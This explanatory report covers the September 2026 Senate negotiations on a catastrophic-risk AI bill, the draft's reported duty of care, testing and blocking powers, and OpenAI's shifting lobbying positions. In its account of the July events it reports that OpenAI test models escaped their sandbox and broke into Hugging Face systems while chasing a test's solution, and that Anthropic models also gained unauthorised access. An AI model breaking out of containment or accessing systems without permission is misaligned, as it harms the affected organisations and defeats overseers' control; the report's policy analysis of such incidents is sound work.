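# AI industry positions on the September 2026 bipartisan Senate AI safety talks

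## The Senate talks and what Semafor reported

In September 2026, US senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a bill on catastrophic risks from the most capable AI models. These are risks of mass death or very large damage, for example from biological or nuclear threats. The senators had not published the bill's text, so the public knew about it only from press accounts.

The companies that such a law would bind disagreed about the talks. On 14 September, the news outlet Semafor reported that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was the most supportive, while its rival Anthropic, the maker of Claude, was sceptical, as were Democrats and AI safety groups. Anthropic's doubts about a safety bill seem odd at first, because it has long pitched itself as the more safety-minded of the leading AI companies, as Huamani wrote in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about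 the dangers of AI development* (2026).

### The senators and the committee

Cruz, a Texas Republican, chairs the Senate Commerce Committee. The committee has key jurisdiction over AI, according to Axios' *Thune urges "light touch" on AI regulations* (2025), and Cruz had already said he wanted only light-touch rules for the technology. Thune, a South Dakota Republican, is the Senate Majority Leader and largely decides which bills get time on the floor. Aides said in Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) that the new bill built on an AI innovation and accountability bill that Thune and Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, had moved through committee in the previous Congress.

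The group included a committee chair, the majority leader and a senior member of the other party, and few Senate bills start with better sponsors. Most legislation needs 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to end debate, so Republicans could not pass a bill alone. But Maria Cantwell of Washington, the Commerce Committee's lead Democrat, was not part of the negotiations, though she had given feedback in the past, and she had her own objections.

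Before a bill leaves committee, it normally goes through a markup, a session where members debate the text, vote on amendments and decide whether to send the bill to the full Senate. The chair schedules the markup, so Cruz's views on timing mattered nearly as much to the Senate talks as his views on the text.

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time, and a frontier developer is a company that builds such models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Each bill defines these categories differently. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the Commerce Department's AI testing and standards body, which makes it an obvious place for any federal testing of models. Preemption is when a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter. It matters now because some states have acted while Congress has not. LaCasse reported in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US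 Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026) that California's governor had just signed two AI safety bills.

### From the July breach to the weekend of 12 September

The effort began before the September alarm. At a hearing on 30 July, Klobuchar said that she and Thune would advance a bill on AI risks "immediately" after Congress's August recess, according to Whitford's *US AI bill on horizon with Senate leader as cosponsor* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had met Cruz on Capitol Hill the day before. Lau, Frame and colleagues' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* includes a photograph of Altman leaving, but the photograph is not evidence of what they discussed.

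By then Congress had a concrete incident to worry about. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that models it was testing had escaped their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, and had compromised parts of the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) relayed OpenAI's account that it had deliberately lowered the models' safeguards for an internal hacking test, and that the models broke out while trying to get the test's solution. Huamani wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart that their models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, and that both companies paused some evaluations while they added monitoring.

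On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, as Hajdari reported in *A gamble with our lives* (2026). Coxon wrote on X that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

Coxon's warning is weaker as evidence about Anthropic than its reach might suggest. He had spent three years in research at OpenAI and Anthropic together, but only four months of that at Anthropic. He said in Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors. His fear was about what came next: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." On the other hand, he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, which makes it hard to read the warning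 as marketing for his employer. (He still held equity in OpenAI.)

Senators responded within a day or two. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, wrote to Altman on 9 September to open an investigation of the Hugging Face breach. According to Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026), Hawley called OpenAI "reckless" for continuing its tests after detecting rogue behaviour and set a 1 October deadline for answers to 16 questions. Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, asked Altman to give federal cybersecurity agencies immediate access to information for assessing OpenAI's models. According to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026), OpenAI replied that it had investigated extensively and published a detailed report. The company also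 published a post on 9 September asking Congress to act.

The Senate talks became public in the same two days. Gold, Semafor's senior technology correspondent, reported on 10 September in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (2026) that the Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune bill might appear as early as the following week. Her sources called it the only option with a chance before 2027. Klobuchar told Gold she was working towards agreement on "commonsense guardrails to address the risks posed by AI systems". Cruz posted on X that the three were working on "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats".

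Klobuchar's description would cover an AI system that breaks into another company's servers, the kind of incident that had just set off two Senate inquiries, but Cruz's, read literally, would not. Short public statements are a poor guide to a legal text, but the difference is some sign that the negotiators had yet to settle how broad the bill should be.

LaCasse, summarising Semafor's reporting, wrote that Coxon's resignation had largely motivated the bill. His resignation cannot be the bill's origin, because Klobuchar announced the bill on 30 July, almost six weeks before he resigned. It probably added urgency and drew attention to the bill. But by 11 September Semafor was reporting disputes among the senators over how far the legislation should go, and Cantwell had posted her concerns on X. Gold, in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (2026), still called the bill the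 most likely vehicle for action that year.

The next day the heads of the companies joined in. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, gave the timetable for Saturday 12 September:

- At 10 a.m. Eastern time Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay of about 3,800 words, *We Must Pace the Frontier*.
- About an hour later Elon Musk, who heads SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), wrote "Dario is right".
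- At 12:30 p.m. Altman agreed on the need "to pace the frontier".
- At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, called the essay's direction correct and added that the details needed work.

Amodei began his argument with the Hugging Face breach, which he thought could have gone far worse. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents (models that carry out computer tasks by themselves) might be able to take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He therefore wanted companies to improve their models more slowly. As a first step, Anthropic would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, whether or not anyone else did. Altman said OpenAI would give evaluators access too.

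Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, came closest to taking a position on the Senate draft when she followed the essay with a call for a national law that would require testing of frontier models and let the government stop those it found unsafe. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, quoted her post alongside a hostile one from the venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya, who thought Amodei was arguing for concentrating economic power in Anthropic.

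David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI czar, had a sharper objection. He argued that if OpenAI and Anthropic believe progress is too fast, they can slow down today without a law. If they don't, Sacks wrote, people will know the campaign was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt by big firms to get rules that suit them. He has a point about sincerity, because a company that asks for restraint can show some first. Anthropic's offer to outside evaluators was a small step of that kind. But he ignores the reason to want a law, which is that a company that slows down alone may let a rival take the lead. Amodei applied the same reasoning to China, conceding that American companies could slow down only as much as their lead over Chinese projects allowed.

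Republican leaders sided with Sacks. On Sunday 13 September, House Speaker Mike Johnson rejected an emergency moratorium and proposed a summit of Trump, congressional leaders and the heads of the AI companies. Trump, speaking in Ireland, blamed the warnings on "negative forces". By contrast, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont wanted to ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI. In *Washington's AI paralysis*, Basu (2026) judged agreement on federal regulation "almost unimaginable this year" and pointed out that any serious bill would also have to survive Trump's veto. He listed the Thune and Klobuchar plan among the narrower options.

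### Semafor's report of 14 September

In *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, Gold and Wu (2026) argued that the chief executives' sudden agreement over the weekend hid the fact that Congress had no consensus. They reported that OpenAI "remains most supportive" of the Senate Commerce Committee talks, "despite skepticism from Anthropic, Democrats, and AI safety groups". The sceptics complained that the negotiations "risk letting the industry self-police".

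That is a ranking by support for the talks, and it doesn't show that OpenAI backed the bill or that Anthropic opposed regulation. A company can want negotiations to succeed while disliking much of the text. It can also want a strong federal law but expect a particular negotiation to produce a weak one. Heck's post two days earlier suggests that this second description fits Anthropic, since she was asking for mandatory testing and a power to block models. OpenAI was also calling for mandatory national requirements, so both companies supported federal rules in general.

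No outsider could check either company's judgement against the text, but frontier developers and advocacy groups were already giving Senate staff feedback on the draft, as Gold had reported on 10 September. The companies' views were therefore presumably informed, but the draft was still changing, partly at the companies' suggestion. "Most supportive" on 14 September might therefore refer to a different text from the one a company had read a week before.

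The scepticism reported among Democrats cannot have extended to the whole party, since Klobuchar, one of the three negotiators, is a Democrat. Semafor's sentence also leaves unclear how the remaining developers ranked. Musk and Hassabis had endorsed Amodei's essay, but that doesn't show what SpaceXAI or Google thought of a Senate bill.

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), also published on 14 September, relayed a Reuters report that the negotiators wanted a federal power to block unsafe models, an override of state AI laws, and a duty of care for AI companies, meaning a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. The blocking power would, at least on paper, go beyond the self-policing that critics alleged. Whether the critics were right would depend on who ran the tests and how hard the power was to use. Some Republicans saw nothing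 wrong with self-policing. "They can self-police, they can self-regulate," Johnson told reporters on 15 September.

Gold and Wu had also written that the talks could advance that week. Roll Call reported that Cruz said on the 15th that his committee was "working hard" on a possible markup, but that the question was whether the two parties could agree. Thune was unsure that the bill would get any traction. A day later, Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that the window for action before the November midterms was essentially shut.

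## What the draft bill would have required

Nearly everything the public knows about the Senate draft comes from three news stories. On 11 September, Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reported the main terms for Reuters, citing two Senate aides, a lobbyist involved in the negotiations and a person familiar with the deliberations. Three days later, Rozen (2026), in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, described the powers the commerce secretary would get, citing a Senate aide and a lobbyist. Kight (2026), in *Thune believes Trump is willing to listen on AI guardrails*, reported for Axios on a 23 September interview in which Thune discussed the bill on the record.

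The aides and lobbyists spoke anonymously, and people in those jobs often have an interest in how others see a bill. Thune knew the text as a negotiator, but he was also defending it, and Kight paraphrased most of what he told her. Rozen wrote on 11 September that the senators were still negotiating all of the terms, and they had not finished by the end of the month. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026), published on 29 September, quotes Cruz as saying, "We don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill." Some provisions may therefore have changed or been dropped after sources described them.

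### The duty of care

Two Senate aides told Rozen that the bill would create a duty of care for AI developers. An aide said that companies would need to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks.

Such a duty is a standard of conduct and not a list of tasks, so someone has to judge whether a company met it. In an ordinary negligence case that someone is a court, and the judgement comes after a person has been hurt. The Senate draft would have moved it earlier. According to the aide and the lobbyist in Rozen's second report, the commerce secretary could ask a developer at any point for proof that it was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. (They did not mention any limit on when the secretary could ask, though the text may have had one.)

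Reuters could not establish what would count as "reasonable", and the definition would greatly affect what developers had to do. Suppose a developer finds that its new model gives useful help with making a pathogen, and adds a filter that stops most such requests but not all. That might be reasonable if the test is what other developers do, but it might not be if the test is how many people could die when the filter fails. If common industry practice set the standard, the law would mostly require frontier developers to do what they already do, and the sceptics' complaint in Gold and Wu about self-policing would be fair.

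The two Reuters reports also differ on what companies would have had to prevent, which was "catastrophic risks" on 11 September and harm on 14 September. The later wording was probably shorthand, because that report's headline still refers to catastrophe, and Thune told reporters the same day that he wanted guardrails around the "more consequential threats". Read literally, it would also cover bad medical advice and defamation. The 11 September headline refers to "known" major risks, but nobody in the article describes the duty that way, and a headline is weak evidence of what a legal text says. The word would matter in the bill because a duty to deal with known risks is weaker than a duty to deal with foreseeable ones, since a company can avoid knowing about a risk by not looking for it.

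Neither Rozen nor Kight reported a penalty for breaking the duty or a right for injured people to sue. Without either, enforcing the duty would depend heavily on the bill's other powers.

### Proof, testing and reports

Besides asking for proof, the commerce secretary could send government auditors to test a company's products, according to the same aide and lobbyist in Rozen's second report. They did not say who the auditors would be, though CAISI was the most likely choice.

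Nine days later Thune described what sounds like a weaker version. He told Kight that the bill's language would let companies opt into pre-deployment testing, which checks a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour before release. Democrats wanted to make the testing compulsory.

These accounts can both be true. The secretary might have had the power to send testers to a particular company, even if companies did not have to submit each new model for testing before launch. A developer could then lawfully release an untested model unless the secretary stepped in first. The negotiators may instead have dropped or weakened the auditor provision between the 14th and the 23rd. The first explanation seems more likely, since it doesn't require the text to have changed, but neither Thune nor the anonymous sources addressed the other's account.

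Klobuchar told Reuters on both the 11th and the 14th that she was working towards an agreement that included "requiring developers to work with government experts to verify and test models", but Thune's remark suggests that this requirement was not yet in the text. Franklin Square Tech Weekly's *It's the Final Countdown*, a policy newsletter, listed mandatory safety testing among the issues that had already pushed the legislation past the August recess.

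The reporting duty appears only in Kight's account. Companies would have to report any serious risks with their frontier models and come up with plans to address them. She did not say who would receive the reports, how soon companies would have to file them or whether they would be public. In July, Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to* relayed a report from Punchbowl, a news outlet that covers Congress, that Anthropic was pushing for a requirement to disclose risks publicly, so the July version of the bill probably had no such requirement, or only a weak one.

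### The power to block a release

The strongest provision would have let the federal government block the release of models it judged unsafe. Rozen's sources for this were one Senate aide and the person familiar with the deliberations. Companies could have challenged the decision in federal court. The extent and form of the government's power were still under discussion.

Her description could describe two different laws. In one, an official who finds a model unsafe orders the company not to release it. The company has to obey, and if it disagrees, it has to sue. In the other, the government must first ask a judge for an injunction, a court order forbidding the release. The company can release the model until the judge agrees, and the government has to prove its case.

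The choice matters because a new model may be out of date within months. A company could win its lawsuit under the first law and still lose most of the model's value. The second law could allow a dangerous model into public use before a judge had reviewed the case.

Rozen's sources described features of both designs. A Senate aide and the lobbyist said the measure would "involve federal courts" if the government wanted to block a release, which fits the second design. A right to challenge "that decision" fits the first, in which an official has already decided. An earlier version seems to have relied on injunctions. Newsquawk's July item mentions an "ongoing injunction power" for the Commerce Department, to which Anthropic objected. The item does not explain the phrase, but "ongoing" might mean that the department could act at any time after a release as well as before it.

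Thune did not mention a blocking power in Kight's published account. Her summary of the bill is only a few sentences long, so the omission isn't good evidence that the power had been dropped. But it does mean that the only sources for the blocking power, the toughest provision in the draft, were anonymous.

### Which models, and which state laws

The bill would apply to "AI models with the most advanced capabilities", in Rozen's words, but nobody reported the threshold. A bill could set one by the computing power used to train a model, the developer's revenue or the model's performance on tests, and each would cover a different set of companies. On 11 September Rozen named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies with the most advanced models, but on 14 September she named only Anthropic and OpenAI. These were her own examples for readers, so her omission of Google does not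 show that the senators had exempted it.

The draft would also have stopped states from enforcing some of their own AI laws. Two Senate aides told Rozen that this preemption covered laws on "certain risks posed by AI models", and one gave examples, including a bad actor's use of an AI system to design nuclear or biological weapons. Stan's summary omits this limit and describes the draft as overriding state AI laws in general. Under the preemption the aides described, a state could presumably still enforce a law about AI in hiring, but a state law about catastrophic risks could be blocked. The exact scope is unclear because the full list of risks was not public.

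By 14 September, another lobbyist and a Senate aide told Rozen, the override was in the part of the bill on federal courts and blocked releases. The negotiators may have seen this as a trade in which states gave up their laws on the gravest risks and the federal government gained the power to stop a model. The placement may also have been incidental. Whether the federal government should override the states at all was a separate and bitter dispute.

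### The bill Thune had in mind

Thune told Kight that "our bill" supplied a plan and some guardrails. Kight explained that he meant a bill he had introduced with Klobuchar in past years, which they had not yet reintroduced in the current Congress. This was almost certainly S. 3312, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023* (2023), which Thune introduced on 15 November 2023 with Klobuchar as the first listed cosponsor. Its official purpose was "to provide a framework for artificial intelligence innovation and accountability", which matches what Senate aides told Roll Call about the new bill's predecessor. In December 2024, Cantwell, then chair of the Commerce Committee, sent the full Senate a rewritten version, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2024* (2024). It went no further before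 that Congress ended.

However, the old text lacks the provisions Kight described. It does not define frontier models or catastrophic risks, and it does not set up voluntary testing before release. Thune's 2026 bill must have been a substantial rewrite, even if he thought of it as the same bill.

The main difference is that the old bill regulated uses of AI, whereas the Senate draft regulated models. A press release from Senator John Thune's office, *Thune, Klobuchar Lead Commerce Committee Colleagues in Introducing Bipartisan AI Bill* (2023), presented the old bill as one about "the highest-impact applications of AI". The old bill had two tiers. A "high-impact" system was one that made decisions about a person's access to things like housing, jobs, credit or health care. A "critical-impact" system was one used to collect biometric data without consent, to run critical infrastructure or in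 criminal justice. Systems in both tiers also had to pose a significant risk to safety or constitutional rights. A general-purpose chatbot that could help someone design a virus would have fallen outside both tiers, unless somebody used it in one of these ways.

Most of the duties fell on the deployer, meaning the organisation that used or operated the system. The developer mainly had to give deployers the information they needed. In the 2024 version the reporting worked like this:

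- The deployer of a high-impact system sent the commerce secretary a transparency report before deployment and every year afterwards. It described how the organisation measured and managed the system's risks.
- The deployer of a critical-impact system carried out a risk assessment at least 30 days before deployment, and updated it at least every two years.
- It then had 90 days from finishing the assessment to send the secretary a report on it.

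Under the last two deadlines, a company that finished its assessment exactly 30 days before launch could lawfully have sent in the report 60 days after launch. Even if the report arrived promptly, the bill would have barred the secretary from using it to keep a critical-impact system off the market. Companies could also have withheld trade secrets and confidential business information.

Companies would also have had to certify to the secretary that their critical-impact systems met standards for testing and evaluation. The secretary would have issued these standards with advice from a committee of up to 15 people from companies, universities, non-profits and labour organisations. A company could not have certified a system if, using reasonable care, it would have known that the certificate was materially false or misleading. The 2023 version called this process "self-certification" and the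 2024 version called it "certification", but in both versions companies certified their own systems. The secretary would have had a year to write a plan before issuing any standards, and a standard would normally have taken effect at least 180 days after it was issued.

The 2024 U.S. Senate text would have let the secretary investigate a company, order it to fix a violation and fine it up to $300,000 or twice the value of the AI product, whichever was greater. If a company broke the law on purpose, the secretary could have banned it from deploying the system. The attorney general could also have asked a federal court to stop violations of the certification rules. These powers applied only to companies that had broken the bill's rules, so the government could not have used them to block a dangerous system whose owner had complied.

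The Senate draft seems to have kept the old bill's general approach, in which companies find and report their own risks and the Commerce Department oversees them. It added the duty of care, the government auditors, a power to block a model for being unsafe, and the override of state laws. It also moved the burden from the organisations that use AI to the companies that develop the most advanced models.

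The old bill told the secretary to issue testing standards that companies had to meet, after the public comment that federal law requires for regulations. This is close to rulemaking authority, the power to write binding rules that fill in a law's details. Thune told Kight that Cantwell was asking for rulemaking authority at Commerce, and that he worried it could give the executive too much power. Her request suggests that the September text lacked it. If so, no agency could have settled the meaning of "reasonable" in advance through a binding rule, and companies would have had to learn it from the secretary's decisions and the courts.

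The table sets out the reported terms as they stood between 11 and 23 September.

| Provision | Reported content | What remained undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of care | Developers design products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks | What counts as "reasonable"; which risks count |
| Proof and audits | The commerce secretary can demand proof of reasonable steps and send government testers | When testers could go in, and whether this power survived to 23 September |
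| Pre-deployment testing | Companies can opt in | Whether to make it compulsory |
| Risk reports | Companies report serious risks and plan how to address them | Who receives the reports; whether they become public |
| Blocking a release | The government can stop unsafe models; companies can go to federal court | Whether the government needs a judge's order first |
| Models covered | Those with the most advanced capabilities | Where the line falls |
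| State laws | States cannot enforce their own laws on certain AI risks | The full list of risks |

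## OpenAI's case for the talks

OpenAI argued for a federal law in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), published on 9 September, the day before Gold reported that the Senate bill was gaining momentum. In it, Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, wrote that AI capabilities had reached "a new chapter" and that policy needed one too.

Chris Lehane wrote that several serious proposals on frontier safety were taking shape in Congress, and that OpenAI expected to support legislation that "materially raises the safety bar". He did not mention the Senate talks or any particular federal bill.

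### Why OpenAI wanted a law quickly

Lehane pointed to OpenAI research that had found AI agents could complete some tasks that would take skilled researchers several days. He saw this as movement towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems independently build more and more capable successors. He wrote that recursive self-improvement was not happening yet, and that "we should not pursue it" until it was safe. But AI was already speeding up parts of the research behind the next models, so he thought voluntary commitments were no longer enough.

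Lehane also worried that lawmakers had limited time to act. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described a "defenders window", a limited period in which people who protect computer systems can use the best models before powerful attack tools become widespread. Lehane thought lawmakers had a similar window because models from around the world, including open models that anyone can download, would increasingly approach the frontier. A law that binds a handful of American companies would presumably achieve less once many other developers have equally dangerous models.

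Lehane therefore asked Congress to act before it adjourned and to accept a flawed bill if necessary. "We cannot let the perfect become the enemy of the good," he wrote. He expected Congress to strengthen the rules as the technology changed.

Safety groups mostly shared his alarm, but many of them would not have accepted a weak bill. A weak law is better than no law only if it does not displace a stronger one. In a 16 September letter to the Senate, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and others, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, wrote that Congress should not trade strong state laws for weaker federal standards (ARI, 2026).

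A weak law may also be hard to fix later. Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, raised this problem in June in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a markup of an earlier OpenAI proposal with the same title. Khan warned that the override of state laws and the design of new institutions would be the hardest parts to revisit once enacted. Congress can also pass these parts fastest, because they don't depend on tests that scientists have yet to develop.

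Lehane's condition that a bill must raise the safety bar could answer this objection, but he didn't say which bar he meant. If he meant the protection state laws already give, a weak federal bill that overrode California's law would not meet his condition. If he meant existing federal law, which has almost no binding rules for frontier models, nearly any bill would meet it.

### What OpenAI asked Congress to require

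For most of the details, Lehane referred readers to OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the proposal that Khan had marked up. The company published it on 2 June and called it a blueprint. The table compares the requests in Lehane's September post with the Senate draft as sources described it.

| OpenAI's request | Nearest reported term in the Senate draft |
|---|---|
| Common testing requirements | Companies could opt into testing before release; the commerce secretary might have been able to send testers |
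| Assessment by independent organisations | None reported |
| Stronger cybersecurity protections | None reported |
| Rules on reporting incidents | Companies would report serious risks; nobody described a duty to report incidents |
| Monitoring for misalignment, with proof that safeguards work | The secretary could ask for proof of reasonable steps to prevent harm |
| Prompt written notice to organisations whose systems a model has broken into | None reported |
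| Shared measures of progress towards recursive self-improvement | None reported |

("None reported" does not mean that the draft had no such term.)

On paper, OpenAI asked for more than the draft contained on most of these points. The gap was clearest on outside checks. In the blueprint, OpenAI proposed that large frontier developers hire an independent auditor every year. It also wanted organisations certified by CAISI to regularly carry out technical assessments of areas such as security and the powerful models that companies use internally. Its cybersecurity request was mostly about model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, so OpenAI wanted companies to protect unreleased weights from hackers and their own staff.

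Lehane used "misalignment" to mean a model pursuing an objective in ways that violate what people intended or the limits they set. He wanted a legal duty to monitor for it and to show that safeguards worked. The draft's duty of care might have imposed the same requirements, but only if "reasonable steps" included this kind of monitoring.

The proposed written-notice rule would apply if a model, during development or evaluation, bypassed another organisation's security controls without permission and materially accessed, altered or destroyed that organisation's protected systems or confidential information. The developer would then have to notify the affected organisation promptly in writing. The rule would not require it to tell the government or the public, although Lehane separately supported federal reporting of other serious incidents.

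The September version would have required a company to report a breach like the one at Hugging Face, which the June blueprint did not. The blueprint's reporting rule covered critical safety incidents "involving deployed models", but the models that broke into Hugging Face were in an internal test.

Lehane wrote that OpenAI had introduced a "mandatory alignment-evaluation gate" for its own model Astra, to be passed before wider use inside the company. He did not ask Congress to impose such a gate on anyone, although The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* reports that the company also wanted the law to require models to pass alignment evaluations before deployment.

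OpenAI did want compulsory government testing, and the blueprint explained how it would work:

1. Congress would make CAISI permanent and give it money, staff and access to classified computers.
2. Once CAISI had enough capacity, the most capable models would have to go through its evaluation before public release.
3. CAISI would report what it found and recommend changes, but it could not approve or block the release.
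4. The developer would decide whether to release the model, and would publish the findings and its response to them.
5. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, the developer could release the model without penalty.

SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026) noted that Trump had just put the National Security Agency in charge of evaluating risks, while OpenAI wanted a civilian body to do it.

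Khan thought that "mandatory" came close to meaning "advisory" under this design. A developer that disagreed with CAISI could release its model anyway and accept the damage to its reputation. It might also face liability afterwards, but that would not undo a biological attack. She was especially critical of the deadline, because an overworked agency would let models through by default, and she suggested a limited extension instead. She acknowledged that OpenAI's design has the advantage of preventing any single official from censoring a company's release. But the design is poorly suited to the rare disasters that OpenAI gave as the reason for having a law.

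The Senate draft was roughly the reverse of this. Testing before release was optional, at least by Thune's account, but the government could stop an unsafe model. OpenAI was therefore the most supportive company in talks about a power it had argued against three months earlier. It may have expected the negotiators to drop or narrow that power, been willing to accept it in exchange for the override of state laws, or changed its mind after July. Lehane's post slightly supports the last explanation, since he wanted governments to set shared standards for "when and how development should slow or stop", though he did not say who would enforce them.

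### How OpenAI's position changed

OpenAI has not always wanted Congress to regulate it, and its views on government approval have changed more than once. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Altman endorsed licensing for certain AI models. Two years later, with Republicans in control, he told senators that requiring the government's prior approval for models would be "disastrous" (Tech Brew, 2025). The blueprint would not let CAISI block a release, which is much closer to his 2025 view than to his 2023 one.

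The company's attitude to the states changed too. In March 2025, it asked the White House for relief from state AI rules in its response to a call for ideas for Trump's AI Action Plan, when many states were considering new measures (Insurance Journal, 2025). By May 2026, according to Bordelon's (2026) Politico article *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy*, OpenAI's Lehane was persuading Democratic-led states to pass laws that advanced his plan for a national framework.

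The shift is clearest on California's SB 53, a frontier model safety law that the governor signed in September 2025. Its main provisions took effect in January 2026. The Next Web wrote that OpenAI had pushed to toughen a California law "it originally opposed", almost certainly SB 53. Lehane now lists SB 53 among the laws OpenAI has supported, and the blueprint made it one of three models for Congress. He also wrote that OpenAI had argued in California for the written-notice rule, which may be the push that The Next Web described.

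OpenAI calls its strategy reverse federalism. Republicans had tried to have Congress override state AI laws without first settling what would replace them. Under reverse federalism, large states first pass laws that resemble one another. Companies then face something close to a national standard, and Congress eventually adopts it. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026), Lehane described what each state had added by July:

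- California required developers to publish a safety framework and risk assessments.
- New York, with its RAISE Act, showed that a second state could adopt the same approach.
- Illinois, with SB 315, added independent checks of key disclosures.

The strategy is less friendly to states than its name makes it sound. In the blueprint, OpenAI wanted Congress, once the federal framework was in place, to override state laws on the same frontier risks. In July, Lehane also warned states against "mission creep". He wrote that they should not manage significant national security risks or carry out highly technical reviews, because federal experts were better equipped for both.

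Eight weeks later, Lehane endorsed SB 813, a California bill under which the state designates independent organisations to assess AI risks. This is hard to reconcile with the July warning. He wrote that OpenAI still preferred federal assessments but that California could help in the meantime. He acknowledged that the company had previously declined to endorse some of these bills and attributed the change to the recent jump in capabilities.

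He announced support for three other California bills in the same post. AB 1405 set rules for AI auditors, SB 1119 covered children's use of companion chatbots, and AB 1864 required companies that make synthetic DNA to screen orders. OpenAI took little political risk with these endorsements, because the legislature had already passed all four bills. The Next Web reported that the governor had signed two of them on Tuesday, the day before Lehane's post, although Lehane wrote that all four were still on their way to the governor. The new duties are also some way off. LaCasse gives deadlines of January 2028 for California to designate the assessors under SB 813 and January 2029 for the register of auditors.

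OpenAI's position on liability followed a similar course. In spring 2026, it backed an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would have shielded developers from lawsuits over catastrophes if they met certain safety requirements. Weil, a law professor, told Fortune (2026) that the requirements were very weak and that companies would get "near total protection from liability" in return. OpenAI defended the bill as a way to reduce serious harm while getting the technology to people and businesses. By June, it was backing SB 315 instead, and in the blueprint it opposed "blanket safe harbors", meaning general protection from being sued. The blueprint did not specify what legal standard should apply, so OpenAI could still support a narrower shield.

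### Lobbying on Capitol Hill

Altman took the blueprint to the Capitol the day after its release. Semafor reported that he met House Speaker Johnson, the Democratic leaders Hakeem Jeffries and Chuck Schumer, and Sanders. He was also due to see Cantwell. Trump had just signed an order suggesting that companies give the government 30 days to review new models before release. Altman thought lawmakers could reconcile this voluntary scheme with OpenAI's compulsory one. Cantwell was less hopeful, replying "It's June" when a reporter asked if Congress could pass something in 2026.

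Altman returned to Washington on 29 July, eight days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. Accounts differ on what he supported. PYMNTS's *Sam Altman Voices Support for Federal AI Guardrails During DC Visit* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that he backed federal AI legislation. Semafor's *Altman says he supports AI regulation* (2026) reports that he backed legislation "to slow AI development", which goes well beyond anything in the blueprint.

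On the day of Lehane's September post, OpenAI also emailed a number of congressional offices, urging members to "act now to pass foundational AI safety legislation", according to a Punchbowl report that LaCasse relayed. That wording, like Lehane's, could apply to the Senate bill or to several others.

OpenAI was more specific about a bill in the House. On 15 September, at a roundtable with lawmakers in Washington, Lehane backed a provision of the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. The provision would require the largest AI companies to undergo independent audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* described this as the first time the company had supported a federal mandate for third-party assessment. It was the first time OpenAI had backed such a provision in a bill, but the company had already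 proposed compulsory audits in the June blueprint.

OpenAI was encouraging more than one effort at once, and it publicly backed a provision of a House bill without committing itself to the rest. Gold and Wu's "most supportive" probably means that OpenAI took the same approach to the Senate talks and wanted some bill to pass more than it wanted the Senate draft in particular.

### The charge of self-interest

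The Next Web put the case against OpenAI bluntly. Every item on Lehane's list, it argued, is something a well-resourced frontier lab already does. A large company would step over the new legal minimum, while a smaller one would "have to build a department to reach" it. It also found OpenAI's enthusiasm for state laws selective, since the company had said nothing about a proposal by Florida's attorney general for criminal sanctions and a power to suspend AI companies. (Brockman, moreover, personally backs a political fund that campaigns against state AI rules.)

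Lehane had already addressed the point about small companies. He wanted the requirements to apply only to the few well-resourced laboratories building the most capable systems, not to startups, small developers or researchers far from the frontier. He also opposed using safety rules to restrict open models, which compete with OpenAI's products on cost. He argued that public standards would reduce the concentration of power, because frontier laboratories currently write most of their own rules.

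This answers much of the charge, but not all of it. A startup far from the frontier would not face the audits and evaluations, but Khan described them as a "tollbooth" that it would meet on its way into the top tier. How much that matters depends on where Congress sets the threshold and who pays. The cost seems unlikely to decide who can compete, because a company that can afford to train a frontier model can probably afford an audit.

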